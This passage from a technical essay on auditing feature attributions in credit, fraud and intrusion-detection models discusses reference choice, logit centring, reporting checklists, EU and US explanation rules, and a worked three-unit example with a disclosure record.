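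A classifier that can accept an application, reject it or refer it to a person needs centring, because softmax cancels whatever is common to the three logits. The commentary does not mention centring, which is unnecessary for a scorecard with a single total. It does say that if a score falls in a grey band and a person then refuses the application, the lender's reasons must come from both stages. For the classifier, the natural reading is that the first stage chose "refer" over "accept", so the output to explain is the margin between those two classes, not the logit for "reject", which the model did not choose.

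### European rules

EU law describes what an explanation should achieve but does not specify how to calculate it. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) that people subject to automated credit assessments can ask for an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula alone is not enough. The court suggested that a company might meet this duty by explaining how far changes in the personal data would have changed the result.

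That suggestion is close to choosing a reference and a rival class, since it compares the applicant's data with other data and the actual result with another result. But many changes to the data could reverse a refusal, and the ruling does not establish which of them the company should use.

The EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Providers of high-risk systems must also document the system's general logic, its main design choices and the assumptions behind them. After a postponement in 2026, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

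Neither the ruling nor these provisions of the Act mention a reference or centring. An auditor could reasonably treat the reference and centring as design choices that the provider has to document, but a provider could also omit them and still produce a file that looks complete.

### Published reporting schemes

Sarpong and Commey end their survey with a more detailed checklist of ten items, which they present as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The first items cover the model and the exact output, the definition of a feature, and any display steps such as clipping or taking absolute values. The next cover the reference, including the number of samples if there are several, and the method's treatment of absent features, its path or sampling scheme, its mathematical properties and its approximation error. The last three are a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the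 failure modes likely in that setting.

Analysts could report centring with the output or display steps, but the list has no item that requires it. One of the two model answers explains the raw logit of the predicted class for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a blurred image as the baseline. It includes the width of the blur and an integration error below 1 per cent, but readers cannot tell from it how much of each attribution is common to all classes.

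The other model answer concerns credit risk and uses 1,000 training records as the reference. It omits their average predicted risk, because the checklist doesn't require the model's prediction at the reference. A reader therefore doesn't know what level of risk the attributions are measured from. The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's predicted risk and that average, so their total would be 15 percentage points higher if the average were 5 per cent than if it were 20 per cent.

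The Attribution Contract specifies the output more thoroughly than the reference. Its five elements are the score, what is held fixed, the output being explained, the process that generates that output, and the features eligible for attribution. Nguyen sets the reference for a fixed feature to its real value, but the contract does not specify a reference for eligible features.

For an ordinary classifier, the contract's example uses the log-probability of the class, which cancels the part common to all classes. An analyst who copies the example therefore makes a choice about centring, perhaps without knowing it.

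The strictest demands come from network security. Intrusion detectors classify records of network traffic, which must obey certain rules. For instance, a connection that does not use TCP cannot have TCP flags, and the longest packet cannot be shorter than the average one. Attribution methods can query the model on records that break such rules. Even an all-zeros reference breaks a rule under the usual encoding of categories, because it describes a connection with no protocol.

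El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, compared standard settings with settings designed to respect protocol rules. For IG and DeepLIFT, they replaced the zero reference with a training record close to the model's decision threshold. They measured how well the attributions matched the effect of replacing features with their means. Averaged over four datasets, the correlation for a neural network fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for IG and rose from 0.51 to 0.54 for DeepLIFT, so DeepLIFT overtook IG. The new IG setting also treated categories differently along the path, so the change of reference may not account for all of IG's drop.

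The paper concludes that a ranking is credible only if others can audit the queries, references, paths and replacement values behind it. The paper itself falls short of this standard. Its limitations section lists unreported details that an exact replication would need, including data splits, random seeds, rule lists and explainer settings.

Such gaps can affect a result as well as its replication. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares five attribution methods on synthetic tables with three classes. It reports the reference (the mean of the training data), the number of points on IG's path (50) and the order in which it takes absolute values, normalises and averages, but it does not mention centring. In the linear task, each feature has one random weight per class, and the class with the highest total becomes the label. The labels therefore depend only on differences between the totals, but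 the "true" attributions use the raw weights of one class, which include a part common to all three. If the three weights are independent with mean zero, this common part makes up on average a third of their squared size. A method that correctly left it out would score lower as a result.

### A minimum record

A short record can close these gaps. Some of its items come from the schemes above. The rest, marked as inferred in the table below, are based on how rankings changed in the earlier examples.

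The disclosure should have two entries for the reference, one giving its values or sampling rule and the other giving the model's prediction for every class at that reference. Without the second entry, a reader can't tell whether the attributions start from a roughly even prediction across classes or from one already weighted towards the winning class.

For hidden units, the record has to state the layer and exactly where the analyst reads the activation. Suppose a unit's value before ReLU is −4 for the input and −1 for the reference. The difference is −3 before ReLU and 0 after it, so the unit can have a large contribution if the analyst reads the activation before ReLU but none if they read it after.

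The order of the steps also matters, since centring after taking absolute values reduced unit 3's score from 3 to 0 in the example above. Sarpong and Commey ask which display steps the analyst used but not in what order.

An audit should require completeness error to be reported, but should not be decided on that error alone. Nguyen found very large errors on a language model, yet the model's attribution rankings beat random ones on 91 per cent of targets in a deletion test and on 78 per cent in an insertion test. The size of the error correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22).

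A completeness error of zero can also be uninformative. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict Shapley values in a single step, so that a fraud-detection system could produce explanations within milliseconds. These predictions add up correctly by design, even when the individual values are wrong. The researchers therefore compared them with a slower calculation, and an organisation that predicts Shapley values this way should report the same comparison.

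The last item is the date the analyst fixed the output and the reference. The simplest way to prove this date is to file both with the auditor before computing any attributions. If the analyst changes either one later, the record should contain the original and changed versions and the reason for the change.

### The record for the three-unit layer

Suppose an analyst wants to know what a particular input adds to the model's preference for class A over classes B and C, relative to a baseline of average activations. The completed record would look like this.

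| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, input and method | Final layer with the weights given earlier and zero biases; activations 2, 1 and 3; weight × (activation − reference) | Sarpong and Commey |
| Output explained | Centred logit of A | Sarpong and Commey; Nguyen |
| Centring and rival classes | Subtract the mean of all three logits, so B and C count equally | Inferred |
| Reference | Mean activations over the dataset: 1.5, 0 and 2.8 | Sarpong and Commey; El-Mahmoud and colleagues |
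| Prediction at the reference | Logits 7.3, 5.9 and 0.3; probabilities 80.16, 19.77 and 0.07 per cent | Inferred |
| Layer and activation point | Last hidden layer, at the values that the final weights multiply | Inferred |
| Order of steps | Centre, then sort by signed value; no clipping, absolute values or averaging over inputs | Steps from Sarpong and Commey; order inferred |
| Result and completeness error | Contributions 0, 2 and 0.2, which sum to 2.2; output changes by 5 − 2.8 = 2.2; error 0 | Sarpong and Commey |
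| Rankings under other choices | See the next table | Inferred |
| Date of choices | Output and reference filed before the first attribution run | Inferred |

The alternatives come from the sensitivity test described earlier, with two references and four outputs.

| Reference | Raw logit of A | Centred logit of A | Margin of A over B | Margin of A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
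| Mean | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3, 1 |

An auditor can catch some mistakes from the record alone. For example, the raw contributions from the mean baseline sum to 3.7 and the centred ones to 2.2. If the analyst claimed to have centred the contributions but reported a total of 3.7, the auditor would know that the centring step was missing. Completeness can show that the analyst explained a different output from the one stated, but not which output is the right one to explain.

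The record supports the claim that, compared with average activations, unit 2 accounts for most of what this input adds to the model's preference for A. Unit 2 contributes 2 of the 2.2 points. It also ranks first from the mean reference when the analyst compares A with B alone or with C alone, so the claim doesn't depend on how the analyst weights B and C.

The claim "The model relies mainly on unit 1" would fail the audit. Unit 1 does contribute 6 of the 11 points of A's raw logit, measured from a zero baseline, but it ranks last in all six settings that remove the part common to all classes, and it has no effect on the probabilities. The organisation could still report unit 1's contribution to the raw logit, but that contribution is not evidence that the prediction depends on unit 1.

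The ten-item checklist might not have stopped this claim. The organisation could truthfully report a raw logit, a zero reference and no approximation error. It could also report a good faithfulness score, because the ranking that put unit 1 first scored best on the deletion test that set units to zero and tracked the raw logit. The checklist's table of known failure modes does not include contributions common to all classes.

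The record would also not support the broader claim that unit 2 is the model's most important unit. Unit 3 ranks ahead of unit 2 on the centred logit when measured from zero, and the record covers only one input. A claim about the model in general would require measuring the agreement between rankings on each input in a random sample.

### The auditor's own references

Someone who chooses the reference selectively can hide a model's reliance on a feature, so the auditor should rerun the analysis with its own references.

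The auditor should first rerun the attribution method with the organisation's own settings to check that they produce the published ranking. A match confirms only that the ranking was computed correctly, not that it would hold under another reference. In the intrusion-detection study, repeated runs of SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values), IG and DeepLIFT always gave the same top features when the settings were held fixed, whether those were the standard settings or the rule-respecting ones.

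Agreement between two methods can mislead in a similar way. With the rule-respecting settings, the IG and DeepLIFT feature rankings had correlations above 0.91 on two of the four datasets and 0.971 on a third. But the average correlation over all pairs of rule-respecting settings was only 0.366. As El-Mahmoud and colleagues point out, IG and DeepLIFT explained the same network and used references chosen by the same rule. An organisation that presents two matching rankings as independent confirmation should show that the rankings don't share a reference.

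For the new runs, the auditor should choose the references before seeing any results and draw them from the complete records, not from a selection the organisation prepared. At least one reference should differ from the input on each feature that matters to the audit, such as the applicant's postcode.

The auditor doesn't always need the model's weights. Baseline Shapley values require only the model's outputs, and the auditor can calculate margins and centred logits from the class probabilities. The organisation must supply unrounded probabilities for every class. In the three-unit example, class C has a probability of about 0.003 per cent, which a service that rounds to two decimal places would return as zero. The auditor then couldn't calculate the centred logit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

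If the auditor's ranking differs from the organisation's, the two sides need to find out why before either accuses the other of an error. Sarpong and Commey suggest first confirming that both explained the same output with the same definition of a feature, then comparing references and treatments of absent features, and then measuring the approximation error. The two sides should call the result a real disagreement between methods only if all of these match.

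When the auditor's ranking differs from the organisation's, the cause will often be that they used different references. Both rankings can then be correct, and the organisation must state its reference in the published claim. If the auditor's reference fits the organisation's stated question equally well, the claim is too strong even with the reference stated, and the organisation should narrow or withdraw it.

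### Cost

Each extra reference adds computation, but not much for models of the size common in credit and fraud detection. El-Mahmoud and colleagues report that their rule-respecting versions averaged 6.7 milliseconds per explanation for DeepLIFT and 54.6 for IG. The slowest SHAP setting took about 2 seconds.

With two references, a three-class model needs six runs per input, one for each pairing of class and reference. Subtraction then gives all eight rankings in the table above. At the reported speeds, 1,000 decisions take about five and a half minutes with IG and a little over three hours with the slowest SHAP setting. These estimates are rough because the paper does not describe the hardware. In Katakam's tests, IG took about 2 seconds for the 1,000 test records in each dataset.

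Very large models take more computation to audit, and fast approximations help less than they appear to, because a model trained to predict Shapley values learns them for one particular way of representing absent features. Using a different reference means training another such model or running the slow calculation.

The larger expense is probably staff time, since people have to agree on the question, assemble the comparison groups and keep the data. An organisation can limit this by completing one record for each type of explanation it issues, rather than one for each decision, and testing the alternatives on a random sample. It should keep the reference data for as long as the decisions can be challenged. US lenders already have to keep application records, usually for 25 months after they notify the applicant, and could keep the reference data for the same period.

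### Confidential reference data

A lender cannot publish a reference made of accepted loan applicants, because it consists of other people's financial records. For a scorecard or another linear model, the lender can publish the group's averages instead, which are enough to reproduce every attribution. The US commentary already allows the lender to calculate average scores while developing or using the system. The group must be large enough that its averages don't reveal anyone's details.

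For a non-linear model, averages are not enough and the auditor needs the individual records. The auditor can work with them on the organisation's own computers and take away only the rankings and summary figures. The published record would contain the sampling rule, the number of people in the group and the model's average prediction for them.

The same arrangement can protect trade secrets. In C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice held that a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. A company can therefore object to publishing its reference data, but that objection does not justify withholding the data from everyone.

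### Readers who need one answer

The full record is meant for the auditor. A refused applicant cannot do much with its eight rankings, and neither can a doctor with a few minutes per patient. The applicant should get a single short list, with one extra line in the letter stating the comparison behind it, such as "compared with applicants who were only just accepted".

The lender has to decide which comparison determines the principal reasons, and the comparison with people who were only just accepted fits the applicant's situation better. Listing only the reasons that appear under both comparisons does not avoid this choice. In the scorecard example, that list would include missed payments, existing debt and length of credit history, but it would omit income, the largest shortfall against all applicants, and Regulation B does not allow a lender to leave out a principal reason.

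Giving people one simple answer can also make them overconfident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, explanations based on eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they represented absent features. Across 3,735 case reviews, none of the versions improved the accuracy of participants' decisions compared with no explanation, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. The study did not test whether naming the comparison would reduce this unwarranted confidence, but its results weaken the argument for leaving the comparison out.
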